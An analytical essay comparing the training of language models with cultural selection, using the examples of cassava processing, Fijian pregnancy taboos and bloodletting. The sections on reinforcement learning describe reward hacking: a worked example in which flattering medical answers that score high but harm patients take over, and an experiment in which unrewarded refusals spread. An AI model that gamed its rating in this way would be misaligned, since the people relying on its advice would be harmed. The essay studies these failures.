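# Whether AI training signals amount to selection by real-world outcomes

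## What selection by outcomes means, and how language models are trained

Many customs are causally opaque, meaning that they work although the people who follow them cannot say how. Communities that eat poisonous varieties of cassava process the root in a long series of steps that remove the toxin, and few cooks could explain what each step contributes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that such people are right to persist, because learners copied selectively from their predecessors over many generations, which improved the practice without anyone designing it. The case for trusting such a custom is that people lived by it and did better than those who lived by something worse.

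Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give advice on food, medicine and money. Their answers are opaque too, because nobody can fully trace why a model gives one answer rather than another. Developers train each model at length, which makes some answers more likely and others very unlikely. If many generations of use are a reason to trust a custom, is this training a comparable reason to trust a model's answer?

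The argument from survival has critics even when it is applied to customs. Lewens (2024), in *Cultural Selection*, argues that blind copying cannot explain where the cassava techniques came from, and he also gives weight to judicious learning and human agency. So selection explains only part of the customs' quality.

### Selection and its criterion

Selection is a process in which things vary, the variants are passed on, and some criterion determines which ones stay. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) find the same three elements in culture: traits vary, people learn them from one another, and people adopt some more readily than others.

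Selection doesn't require births or deaths. George Price, who worked out a general mathematics of selection in the 1970s, used the example of a shopper who keeps some apples from a batch and rejects the rest. If the shopper prefers red apples, average redness goes up, and that is selection on colour. Lewens recounts that Price also counted Musorgsky's choice of 11 pictures, out of 400 in an exhibition, to turn into music. Because the concept is this broad, the fact that something was selected is not by itself a reason to trust it. Whether to trust it depends on the selection criterion, the event or judgement that decides which variants stay.

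Customs can spread in two ways. A custom may help its followers survive and have more children, who then learn it, or it may simply attract learners. Lewens imagines a seductive form of religious celibacy that spreads widely even though its followers leave no descendants. At the other extreme, Lewens imagines a life-saving skill with medicines that is so hard to learn that only the experts' own children pick it up. People's survival is evidence that the medical skill works, while the popularity of celibacy is evidence of its appeal.

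The arithmetic is short. Call a variant's contribution to the next round its fitness. Then

$$\text{new share} = \text{old share} \times \frac{\text{fitness}}{\text{mean fitness}}$$

Suppose half the households in a village soak a toxic root for a long time and 90% of them survive, while the other half soak it briefly and 60% survive. Mean fitness, which here is the average survival rate, is 0.75, so the share of households that soak the root for a long time rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.75 = 0.6.

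Price's equation covers the same change for any measurable trait *z*:

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{cov}(\omega, z) + E_\omega(\Delta z)$$

Here ω is fitness divided by mean fitness. The covariance term is the part of the change due to selection. It is positive when variants with more of the trait also contribute more to the next round. The other term measures how far copies differ from their originals, weighted by fitness. With *z* = 1 for long soaking and 0 for short, and perfect copying, the covariance is 0.1, which equals the rise from 0.5 to 0.6. The trait need not cause survival. If the long-soaking households also happened to paint their doors blue, blue doors would spread too, and the covariance term for blue doors would also be positive.

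### How a language model learns

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In pretraining, a program cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds the model a passage. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this across an enormous body of text.

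Nobody rates anything at this stage, and the criterion is how closely the model's output resembles what people have written. Brinkmann and colleagues describe the result as a model of human culture. That description is fair, and it also bears on how much reason there is to trust what the model produces. The model can pass on a recipe that generations have tested, with its value intact, but it can pass on a common error just as well.

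Developers next collect example answers to typical requests and train the model on them with the same next-token procedure. The model then tends to answer a question, whereas before it might have continued with more questions. The criterion is still likeness to a set of texts, but the set is smaller and better chosen.

In reinforcement learning, the model instead learns from text it produces itself. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a general scheme in which an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, with the goal of maximising the total reward over time. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The model writes an answer, something scores it, and the training program changes the weights so that answers with higher scores become more likely. The score may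 come from human raters, usually through a reward model that predicts which answers raters prefer, or from an automatic check such as a match with a known solution.

### Reinforcement learning as selection

One common method is simple enough to state in a sentence: have the model write many answers, discard the failures, and train it to imitate the rest. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses this under the name success conditioning, where success might be a correct answer or a good human rating. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, write the update as

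$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) = \pi_k(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{V_k(s)}$$

where $\pi_k(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action *a* in state *s* after *k* rounds, $Q_k$ is the expected reward after taking that action, and $V_k$ is the expected reward averaged over all actions. This is the share rule, with probability in place of share and expected reward in place of fitness. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, prove the same formula for an older method that weights each action by the reward it earned.

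When the trait in Price's equation is fitness itself, the covariance term equals the variance of fitness divided by its mean, so the gain relative to the mean is the variance divided by the mean squared. Russo derives the same quantity for one step of success conditioning, so the likeness goes further than notation. Selection gains little when variants barely differ in fitness. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the model picks each half the time. One round of selection raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, about 1% of the way to always choosing the better option.

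The rule also cannot introduce new actions. It only multiplies existing probabilities, so an action that starts at zero probability stays at zero. Brun and Sun prove convergence to the best policy among the actions that the initial model could already take. Pretraining and imitation supply the variation from which the reward selects.

The match is exact only in an idealised setting. Štrupl and colleagues prove their result for the case without function approximation, where each probability can change independently. In a neural network, a change that favours one answer shifts the probabilities of many others. The match also depends on the learning rule. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) treats the replicator equation, the continuous-time form of the share rule, as a simplification, because ordinary gradient ascent on a model's internal scores follows a different curve. Under gradient ascent,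 a rare answer can become less likely for a while even though its reward is above average. However, *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that an idealised version of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, does take the replicator form in the continuous-time limit. The share rule is therefore a good guide to which answers training favours, but it predicts poorly how fast their probabilities change.

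In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to respond as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused questions labelled B. Bob did the reverse, and the questions under the two labels were identical. The team then applied reinforcement learning to the A questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of name. Alice's share of responses rose from about half to nearly all. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A and fell from 0.40 to zero on B. As with the blue doors, the refusals spread because they accompanied something the criterion favoured. Because the team built the model to behave this way, the result shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often ordinary training goes wrong.

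Training is therefore selection in the formal sense, and the dispute is about the criterion it selects by. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)* (Mattsson, 2025) applies replicator dynamics to a simple game model of training on human feedback. In this model, the same dynamics lead to the behaviour the developers want when the judge is ideal, but reward misaligned behaviour when the judge is biased.

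One large difference is that a developer adjusts a single set of weights, and no population lives or dies. The "population" in all this mathematics is a way of reading a probability distribution. *Survival of the Fittest* (2024) makes this explicit, with each possible action standing for a type and its probability for that type's share. The lack of a real population hardly disqualifies training as selection, since Price's apples do not reproduce either. But it does remove the feature that made opaque customs worth trusting. A soaking method that kills its followers loses them whatever anybody thinks of it, while a harmful answer becomes rarer only if it gets a lower score.

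### Selecting on a proxy

The score usually measures a proxy, something that stands in for the outcome. The outcome is what happens to people or the world because somebody followed the advice. Suppose that across a model's candidate answers both quantities follow a normal distribution with correlation *r*, and measure each in standard deviations from its mean. An answer with proxy score *p* then has an expected outcome of *r* × *p*, so

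$$\text{expected outcome gain} = r \times \text{proxy gain}$$

This is again Price's covariance term, applied to a trait that the criterion does not measure. Fitness depends only on the proxy, so selection changes the outcome only to the extent that the outcome covaries with the proxy.

If ratings are normally distributed, the highest-rated of ten answers will on average be rated about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With *r* = 0.6, the expected gain in outcome is 0.92. With *r* = −0.2, it is −0.31, which is worse than picking an answer at random. The best of a hundred answers is rated about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain in outcome is 1.50 when *r* = 0.6 and −0.50 when *r* = −0.2. Stronger selection therefore enlarges the expected effect on the outcome, whether that effect is good or bad.

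The formula treats *r* as fixed, but *r* often varies, partly for a harmless reason. Among the top tenth of answers by proxy score, a correlation of 0.6 shrinks to about 0.29 only because those answers differ less from one another on the proxy. Under the assumption of normality, each further unit of proxy score still brings the same expected benefit.

The damaging case is the one where a few answers score high by a route that does not help anyone. While they are rare they barely affect *r*, but the share rule multiplies them every round. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a medical question. Ordinary answers score 0.4 and change nothing for the patient (outcome 0), careful ones score 0.6 and help (outcome 1), and flattering ones score 0.9 and do harm (outcome −1). Repeated use of the share rule gives:

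| Updates | Ordinary | Careful | Flattering | Mean score | Mean outcome | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 15% | 77% | 8% | 0.59 | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| 10 | 1% | 46% | 53% | 0.76 | −0.08 | −0.98 |

Patients do better with each of the first four updates. By the fourth, the correlation has already changed sign, although anyone who checked would still conclude from the patients' improvement that ratings are a good guide. After ten updates, patients are worse off than at the start, even though the score has risen the whole time. These numbers are invented, and the speed of the change depends on them. Earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is usually called reward hacking. Russo notes a related risk when developers count only results above some threshold as successes, which can speed up improvement but may also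 pull training away from the true objective.

### Four questions to put to any signal

Whether a given custom or training signal carries the warrant of survival depends on four things.

1. What event decides which variants stay? It may be a death, a thumbs-up or a passed software test, and *r* is the correlation between that event and what happens to people.
2. After what delay does it come? A harm that appears after the deciding event cannot affect the decision. A rater can score an answer within seconds, before anyone has acted on it, and a custom whose damage takes decades may spread a long way first.
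3. Who bears the consequence? When the person who follows a custom is also the one who falls ill, a bad custom can lose followers even if nobody works out the cause. A rater who approves poor investment advice keeps their own savings.
4. Can the thing judged influence the judgement? No recipe can talk a body out of being poisoned. An answer can flatter its rater, though, and a program can sometimes tamper with the test that checks it, in which case selection favours skill at influencing the judge, whether or not the advice is any good.

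## Cassava detoxification and food taboos in pregnancy

Cassava, or manioc, is a starchy root that yields well in poor soil and survives drought. Farmers on the southern edge of the Amazon basin domesticated it about 10,000 years ago. Its bitter varieties are poisonous, yet they are a staple for more than 600 million people, according to *Children’s cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*. The Amazonian way of preparing the root is the best-known example of a causally opaque custom, and it is a hard test for the argument from survival because badly prepared cassava may take years to make people ill.

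### How bitter cassava becomes safe to eat

Cassava root contains linamarin, a sugar compound that can release cyanide. An enzyme that breaks linamarin down sits in a different part of the cell, and the two mix when an insect or a grater ruptures the cells. *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots* explains that the enzyme turns linamarin into an intermediate compound, which then breaks down and releases hydrogen cyanide, a volatile poison that stops cells from using oxygen. Fresh bitter roots often hold 100 to 500 milligrams of potential cyanide per kilogram, while the international limit for cassava flour is 10 milligrams.

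To make the root safe, a cook has to release the cyanide and let it evaporate or wash away. Cooking a whole root hinders this because heat disables the enzyme before it has released much cyanide. *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides* reports that boiling, steaming, baking or frying fresh roots usually leaves at least half the cyanide.

The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon have a more elaborate way of processing cassava, which Henrich describes in a chapter of *The Secret of Our Success*, long passages of which appear in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*. Women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate it into fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink. The fibre and starch must stand for two more days before they are baked and eaten.

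Scraping removes the outer layer, where the poison is most concentrated. *Naturally Occurring Plant Food Toxicants and the Role of Food Processing Methods* gives 650 parts per million for the peel of bitter cassava and 310 for the flesh. Grating mixes the linamarin with the enzyme that breaks it down, and *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* ranks pounding or crushing as the most effective way to remove linamarin for the same reason. Washing moves soluble compounds into the liquid. Boiling works badly on a whole root, but it works on the liquid because the enzyme has already acted on the linamarin and heat drives off the cyanide gas this released. While the solids stand, the enzyme and microbes continue to break down what remains, and baking then drives off more of the gas. *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, by Mercier and Morin, reports that the anthropologist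 Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide through these stages and found that it fell at every one, ending at a negligible level.

Detoxifying cassava takes Tukanoan women about a quarter of their day. In *Why “Bitter” Cassava?*, Wilson and Dufour (2002) note that the Tukanoans mostly plant high-cyanide cassava even though a low-cyanide kind is available, and they examine whether higher yields explain the choice. Most indigenous growers in Amazonia share the preference, according to Wilson and Dufour (2017) in *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*. The poison also protects the crop from insects. So whatever process shaped the custom had to produce both a productive but dangerous plant and a procedure that makes it edible.

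### Why the last steps are hard to justify

A large dose of cyanide makes a person ill the same day. Smaller doses, repeated over years, can cause goitre, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs, and the food containing them may taste fine.

Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who decides to think for herself. She concludes that the processing is meant to remove the bitter taste, tries leaving steps out, and finds that a much shorter method also removes the bitterness. Nobody falls ill at first, and she has more time for her children. Years or decades later her family develops chronic cyanide poisoning, but she has little reason to connect it with the bread. She has probably never seen a case, because the full procedure works. Even in a place where swollen necks were common, most people would have eaten cassava for years with no apparent harm.

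One household's evidence therefore favours the shortcut. This opacity is worse than a mere lack of explanation, because a sensible person would arrive at a wrong explanation and do damage by acting on it. Henrich argues that natural selection therefore favoured a human disposition to copy such procedures whole, on faith.

Laboratory experiments provide evidence of this disposition. In a typical experiment, a demonstrator includes some unnecessary actions while opening a puzzle box to get a toy or a snack. Children and adults copy these actions, even when they are alone or have been told to leave them out. They copy more when the demonstrator is older or more prestigious, and when it is hard enough to see how the task works, the tendency increases with age. Kalahari foragers are at least as prone to it as Western undergraduates. People can evidently keep following steps that they cannot justify.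 The experiments don't show that Tukanoan women keep the two-day wait because of this disposition, and Mercier and Morin have another explanation, discussed below.

### Konzo

Cassava still poisons people in Africa. Konzo is a paralysis of the legs that comes on suddenly and then gets no worse. Researchers associate it with a monotonous diet of bitter cassava, and many cases occur in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Even children without konzo in the affected districts show cognitive impairment compared with children elsewhere. The harm may begin at age one, when children move from breast milk to cassava porridge.

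Henrich says that Amerindian societies that have eaten bitter cassava for thousands of years show no sign of chronic cyanide poisoning. The contrast with poisoning in Africa does not establish that Africans received the plant without the detoxification procedure. If they did, the comparison would be close to a natural experiment, since the two groups ate the same crop but differed in how they processed it and in their health.

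However, the comparison is looser than that because diets differ as well as customs. *Cassava consumption and the occurrence of cyanide in cassava* warns that people who eat too little protein may be especially vulnerable. The body converts cyanide to a less toxic compound, thiocyanate, as *Edible Tubers as a Source of Bioactive Compounds in Baked Goods* describes. The sulphur for this reaction comes largely from protein, so a poorly fed person may be harmed by a dose that a better-fed person tolerates.

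Some African communities also had an effective procedure and stopped using it. A reader's comment on Mercier and Morin's essay quotes the physician Hans Rosling on an outbreak of paralysis he investigated in Mozambique in 1981. Everyone there knew that cassava needed three days of processing, and nobody had heard of a poisoning. Then the harvest failed and the government offered record prices for processed cassava. Farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate unprocessed roots.

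Rosling's account is good evidence that the processing protected people, since the illness appeared in the season when they skipped it. It doesn't support the idea that such a procedure takes a very long time to develop. Cassava reached Africa only after 1500, about twenty generations ago, so the farmers' ancestors must have either learned the three-day method from someone who already used it or worked it out fairly quickly.

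### Fish taboos in Fiji

*The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) provides better measurements, from three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji. Reef fish are the main source of protein there, and some carry ciguatera toxins. A microscopic organism that lives among seaweeds produces the toxins. They build up along the food chain, so large predators carry the most. Poisoning causes diarrhoea and odd sensations such as tingling, can last for months and occasionally kills. The toxins can also harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58% reported at least one poisoning, and those who had been poisoned averaged 2.1 episodes.

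Women on the island avoid certain foods while pregnant or breastfeeding. The researchers asked mothers to list these foods freely and then took them through a checklist of 17. Five of these were toxic: moray eel, barracuda, rock cod and, more moderately, shark and sea turtle. For each of the five, more than 87% of the women said it was forbidden in pregnancy. Between 13% and 37% said the same of each of octopus, porcupine fish, freshwater eel, land meat and spices, and less than 5% said so of each of the other seven foods, which included yams and fruit. The chance of picking exactly the toxic five at random from the 17 is 1 in 6,188. Luck is a poor explanation for the match, even though the picks are hardly independent, since big reef predators have a good deal in common.

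Nearly everybody kept the taboos, which left no group of violators for comparison, so the researchers compared women with themselves at other times of life, using interviews with 75 women about 269 pregnancies. The women had 7.0 poisonings per 100 years of life outside pregnancy and breastfeeding, 4.3 during pregnancy, and 2.7 during breastfeeding. Many women can't stand the smell of any fish in the first three months of pregnancy, which lowers the rate regardless of any taboo, so the fairer figure for pregnancy is the 4.8 of the last 28 weeks. By that measure, the rate was about 30% lower in pregnancy, and it was about 60% lower in breastfeeding.

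Henrich and Henrich say that this does not prove the taboos cause the reduction, since other things change in a woman's life at the same time. In favour of the taboos, they point out that breastfeeding women crave fish and need more food, which ought to raise their risk. But poisoning is rarer during breastfeeding than in pregnancy, even though the taboos are looser then, with only a slim majority of women avoiding shark and fewer than half avoiding turtle. The researchers suggest that pregnancy makes women more sensitive to toxins, so the same meal is more likely to make them ill. That may well be right, but it means the rates reflect both diet and bodily sensitivity. The rates also depend on women's memories of illnesses that may have happened decades ago.

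Most of the 44 women in the study said they learned the taboos from a mother, grandmother or mother-in-law. Almost a third mentioned elders outside the close family, and almost a quarter mentioned *yalewa vuku*, "wise women" with a reputation for knowing about medicine, birth and child care. Fewer than 5% mentioned their own experience. When the researchers asked villagers who the wise women were, one person received 60 nominations, nearly twice as many as the runner-up, while 111 people received none. Older people and those with a reputation for knowing medicinal plants tended to receive more nominations.

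Henrich and Henrich argue that this mixture keeps the custom accurate. A girl learns from her mother with little effort and may later correct what she learned by listening to someone more respected. If everybody copied only their parents, small errors would accumulate over the generations unless each error caused enough deaths that it died out.

Some errors persist, however. The minority of women who avoid freshwater eels, which are harmless, seem to have generalised from moray eels, which villagers regard as similar. These women also agreed less with the common view of the other foods (87% against 93%), as expected if they had been taught less clearly and filled the gap by analogy. Avoiding eels unnecessarily causes little harm, so illness does little to correct the taboo.

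Social pressure also helps to keep the taboos in place. The study's supplement, *Adaptive Taboos*, records that villagers expected the community to be angry with a woman who broke them. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) point out in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* that such punishment can stabilise a variety of customs, so the near-unanimity in Yasawa is weak evidence that the taboos are good for anyone.

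### How fast health could spread a custom

A custom that improves health can become more common in three ways, which work at very different speeds. Families that follow the custom may raise more children, who learn it at home. People may copy the habits of neighbours who seem healthy, including the custom. Or whole groups with the custom may outlast groups without it.

The effect of having more surviving children is easy to calculate. When two variants compete, the share rule multiplies the odds in favour of one by a constant *m*, the ratio of their fitnesses, in every generation. A custom that 1% of families follow has odds of 1 to 99, and it reaches 50% when the odds are even, so

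$$n = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln m}$$

With *m* = 1.01 this takes about 460 generations (11,500 years at 25 years per generation), and with *m* = 1.10 about 48 generations (1,200 years).

The Fijian figures allow a rough estimate of *m*. The women had spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos account for the whole difference in poisoning rates, they prevented about 0.28 poisonings per woman. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in ten of those poisonings would have killed a foetus or an infant. With 3.6 pregnancies per woman, the advantage comes to less than 1%. At that rate, the taboos would need more than 11,500 years to go from rare to common, and people have lived in Fiji for only about 3,000. The first settlers may have brought the taboos with them, and the toxins may be deadlier to a foetus than assumed here. Still, the taboos are unlikely to have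 spread mainly because women who followed them had more surviving children.

Cassava is a more promising case for this route, because chronic poisoning disables people and a 10% advantage is not absurd. The advantage depends heavily on when the harm occurs, since nerve damage at 50 does not reduce the number of children a woman has already raised, but damage to small children can affect the next generation directly.

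Copying the healthy can be far quicker, since nobody has to wait for a generation to grow up. If the odds rose by 10% a year, the same 48 rounds would take 48 years. But the selection criterion is then somebody's judgement of who is worth copying. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge in a note that the mechanism works only if learners pick out women whose practices are better. They measured the wise women's reputations but did not show that these women had been healthier than others or had lost fewer babies, so the correlation between the judgement and the outcome is unknown.

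Copying healthy people could even spread incomplete cassava detoxification for a while. Henrich imagines a mother who drops the last steps, looks well for years, and has more free time than her neighbours. Anyone who copied the household that seemed to be thriving would copy her shortcut. Copying healthy people would work against the shortcut only once her family fell ill, and by then other families might have adopted it.

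The usual evidence on the survival of whole groups comes from records of extinct New Guinea clans, compiled by Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, Turchin reports that their extinction rates ranged from 1.6% to 31.3% of clans per 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7%. To estimate how fast a custom would spread at these rates, suppose that it halves a clan's risk of extinction and that the surviving clans fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. If a fraction *e* of the clans without the custom disappears in each generation, the ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it grows by a factor of (1 − *e*/2)/(1 − *e*) per generation.

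| Where the advantage comes from | *m* | Generations from 1% to 50% | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| More surviving children, 1% advantage | 1.01 | 460 | 11,500 |
| More surviving children, 10% advantage | 1.10 | 48 | 1,200 |
| Clan survival at the lowest extinction rate | 1.008 | 570 | 14,200 |
| Clan survival at the median rate | 1.10 | 48 | 1,200 |
| Clan survival at the highest rate | 1.23 | 22 | 560 |

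The rows for clans assume stronger selection than was likely. Clans typically disappeared because they lost a war, so a way of preparing food would have to influence a great many wars to halve the risk. Most members of a losing clan survived and scattered to relatives in other clans, presumably taking their recipes with them. Turchin adds that turnover was high only among small neighbouring clans, and a clan's victory can't select between ways of cooking if both clans cook the same way. Whole language groups are more likely to differ in their customs, but they very rarely vanished, and New Guinea still has over 1,000 languages.

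Richerson and colleagues concede that the New Guinea records contain little about which customs the process favoured. They prefer the example of the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan, where we know the custom and how it helped. Nuer rules about bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's, led to larger tribes, which could field larger forces, and the Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the 19th and early 20th centuries. Because the custom helped the Nuer in fighting, their success is no reason to trust their beliefs about food.

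### Taste, quick poisoning and adapted bodies

Mercier and Morin accept that the Tukanoan procedure stores knowledge that one person would struggle to invent, but they doubt that anyone follows it blindly. The laborious early steps have an obvious use because they remove bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. The two-day wait is harder to explain, so they wrote to Dufour to ask whether it affected the taste. She replied that it improves fermentation and gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a texture that people prefer. Tukanoans often remarked on how good a particular woman's bread was. The wait takes time but little effort.

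This considerably weakens Henrich's example, because a cook who shortened the wait would notice worse bread the same week. Mercier and Morin concede that the liking for sour bread could be acquired. Perhaps people first copied the wait and then grew to like the result. They propose giving people from several cultures bread made with and without the wait, to see whether outsiders also prefer the sour bread.

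A possible reply draws on Henrich's chapter, which describes how children in the Mexican highlands gradually learn to enjoy chilli, which babies find repellent, because they want to be like people they admire. If culture can create tastes, selection may have favoured communities that liked their bread sour. Both accounts can be true, but they give different reasons to trust the custom. If people wait because they like the sour taste, the custom is safe only as long as sourness and low cyanide go together. A cook who found a faster way to make the bread sour would lose the protection and have no reason to suspect it.

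A second objection is that cassava poisoning is often fast. At high doses, symptoms such as vomiting, dizziness and rapid breathing begin within minutes, and *Edible Tubers as a Source of Bioactive Compounds in Baked Goods* puts the minimum lethal dose of cyanide at about 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a 60-kilogram person that is 30 milligrams, which 60 to 300 grams of fresh bitter root could supply if it released all its cyanide. People can learn to avoid such fast poisoning without generations of selection. When the reader raised the 1981 outbreak, Mercier answered that Henrich's argument rests on the later part of the processing, where people get no such warning.

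The range of cyanide levels at which cassava does harm without immediate symptoms may be narrower than Henrich suggests. He says that boiling prevents the acute symptoms. But if boiling a whole root leaves half the cyanide, the most toxic varieties would still hold 250 milligrams per kilogram, and a large meal of them might well make someone sick at once. That figure is a rough upper bound, because not all of the cyanide is released in the body. Even so, some shortcuts in processing would soon make people noticeably sick.

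The same objection is stronger in Fiji. Villagers have a name for fish poisoning, *ika gaga*, and their descriptions match the medical literature. They know from experience that fish can make people ill, so a taboo for pregnant women could have begun as caution. Only the danger to the foetus or nursing baby is hard to observe.

Finally, after thousands of years of eating bitter cassava, Amazonian peoples may have evolved to clear cyanide from the body faster than other people do. Their good health would then be weaker evidence that their cooking removes the cyanide. This is conjecture, and Dufour's measurements suggest it isn't needed to explain their health, since food with a negligible amount of cyanide requires no special resistance. If the conjecture were correct, survival would have shaped both the people and the recipe, and outsiders could not assume that the recipe was safe for them.

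### How much is inferred

Nobody observed either custom spreading. Chemists have established what cassava processing does. Henrich and Henrich have established which species Fijian women avoid and from whom they learn the taboos, and have shown that poisoning is rarer when the taboos apply. The claim that differences in health produced these customs is an inference, mostly by elimination. If a practice protects against a danger and its followers can't say why, the reasoning goes, selection must have produced it. The inference is weak where people could have noticed the danger themselves, as with fish poisoning in adults and raw bitter cassava. It is strongest for the two-day wait, though taste could also explain that.

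A direct test would follow families in one community who keep a practice and families who drop it, for long enough to compare how many people fall ill and how many children survive. This wasn't possible in Yasawa because nearly all the women observed the taboos.

The best reason to trust Tukanoan bread is that Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide. Without measurements, a visitor can judge a custom only by its age, and food taboos in pregnancy have a mixed record. Sikuani women in Colombia avoid large carnivorous fish for fear of water spirits, and *Fish consumption during menarche, menstruation, pregnancy and postpartum in Sikuani women* notes that such fish accumulate more pesticides and heavy metals. But *Motivations for food prohibitions during pregnancy and their enforcement mechanisms*, a study from rural Ghana, describes food prohibitions in pregnancy as usually inconsistent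 with medical advice for mother and child. In the fishing villages of Komodo, Indonesia, taboos pass from mother to mother, much as they do in Fiji. According to *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children*, mothers in these villages keep fish from infants and young children because they believe it upsets the stomach, even though fish is among the most nutritious foods they have.

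## Bloodletting and customs kept because they seem to work

European doctors drained patients' blood for more than two thousand years, although it did no good for nearly all the diseases it was meant to cure and sometimes killed. A custom's long use is therefore not enough to show that it works. Doctors today draw blood as a treatment for only a few conditions, such as haemochromatosis, in which the body stores too much iron.

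Historians trace bloodletting back to ancient Egypt, and Wellcome Collection, a museum and library in London, describes it as the backbone of Western medicine for centuries. Greek physicians believed that health depended on a balance of four fluids, one of them blood. Galen, the most influential physician of the Roman Empire, decided how much blood to take based on the patient's age, the season and the weather. Doctors bled patients for conditions ranging from plague, cancer and smallpox to acne and headaches, according to the Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh's *Remote & Rural Remedies*, and in the 1800s Britain imported more than six million leeches a year. Wealth did not protect patients. When George Washington fell ill in 1799, his doctors took about half his blood, and he died.

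### Why so many peoples bleed the sick

Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015), in *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, consider whether bloodletting became common because it worked, because prestigious physicians recommended it, or because people find the idea naturally appealing. They began with eHRAF, a large database of ethnographies that contains reports of therapeutic bloodletting from 60 cultures, on every inhabited continent. In a sample of one culture from each of 60 regions, which reduces the risk of counting related peoples twice, bloodletting appears in 15.

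Many of these peoples had never heard of Galen, so his prestige cannot fully explain bloodletting. They also bled patients for different complaints and in different ways. If they had kept the practice because it cured something, we would expect them to agree more on what it cured.

The researchers then ran transmission chains, in which one participant reads a story and retells it from memory, the next participant receives that version, and so on. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, compares this to the game of broken telephone. The participants were Americans, whose culture no longer practises bloodletting. Stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common therapies. When the healer in the original story cut somewhere away from the pain, retellings also tended to move the cut near the pain, where most of the peoples in the database make it.

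Mercier (2014), in *Toward The Seamless Integration Of The Sciences*, a talk on the website Edge, describes the most striking chains of retellings. In the original story, an Amazonian man with a headache accidentally cut himself with a stone and felt better the next day. After several rounds, in some versions he cut himself on purpose and recovered because of the cut.

This kind of change belongs to the term for imperfect copying in Price's equation. A belief in bloodletting could therefore arise repeatedly without selection, because people misremember accidents in the same direction. The experiments are less informative about why doctors kept bleeding patients for so long. Participants risked nothing by retelling a story and, as Mercier says, need not have believed it, whereas a patient who loses a litre of blood has more reason to wonder whether the treatment works.

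### How a useless remedy can outspread a good one

*From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) shows mathematically that a useless remedy can spread even though patients often give up treatments that fail them. This can happen because people who stay ill keep using the remedy where others can see.

Suppose an illness lasts 2 days with an effective remedy and 10 days with a useless one, and patients take either remedy once a day until they recover. Each patient on the useless remedy takes it ten times, compared with twice for the effective one. If equal numbers of patients start on each, five out of every six treatments that a neighbour sees are useless. A neighbour who falls ill and copies the most familiar treatment will probably choose the useless remedy.

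The model adds the possibility that patients lose patience. Let *c* be the rate at which a sick user converts other people, *r* the rate of recovery under the remedy, *a*(*r*) the rate at which users abandon it, and *d* the death rate. In the simplest version, where people fall ill once and display the remedy only while ill, the average number of converts per user is

$$W = \frac{c}{r + a(r) + d}, \qquad a(r) = a_{\max}\,e^{-kr}$$

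Here *k* determines how strongly recovery discourages people from giving up. A better remedy raises *r*, which shortens the display, but lowers *a*, which lengthens it. A remedy keeps spreading only if *W* is above 1.

In the standard settings of Tanaka and colleagues, a sick user converts 12 people a year, and the illness lasts two months on average without effective treatment. Their figures for how soon users give up imply an *a*<sub>max</sub> of about 40 per year and a *k* of 0.5 years. Putting these into the formula gives:

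| Effect of the remedy | Average time to recover | Average time before giving up | Converts per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents recovery | never | 9 days | 0.3 |
| Halves the rate of recovery | 4 months | 1.3 months | 1.0 |
| None | 2 months | 6 months | 1.5 |
| Doubles the rate of recovery | 1 month | 10 years | 0.99 |

The useless remedy spreads best, and the good one falls just short of replacing itself. Tanaka and colleagues chose the abandonment rate to put the peak exactly on the useless remedy, so the table shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. The peak moves towards harmful remedies if users are more persistent, and towards remedies that work if they give up sooner.

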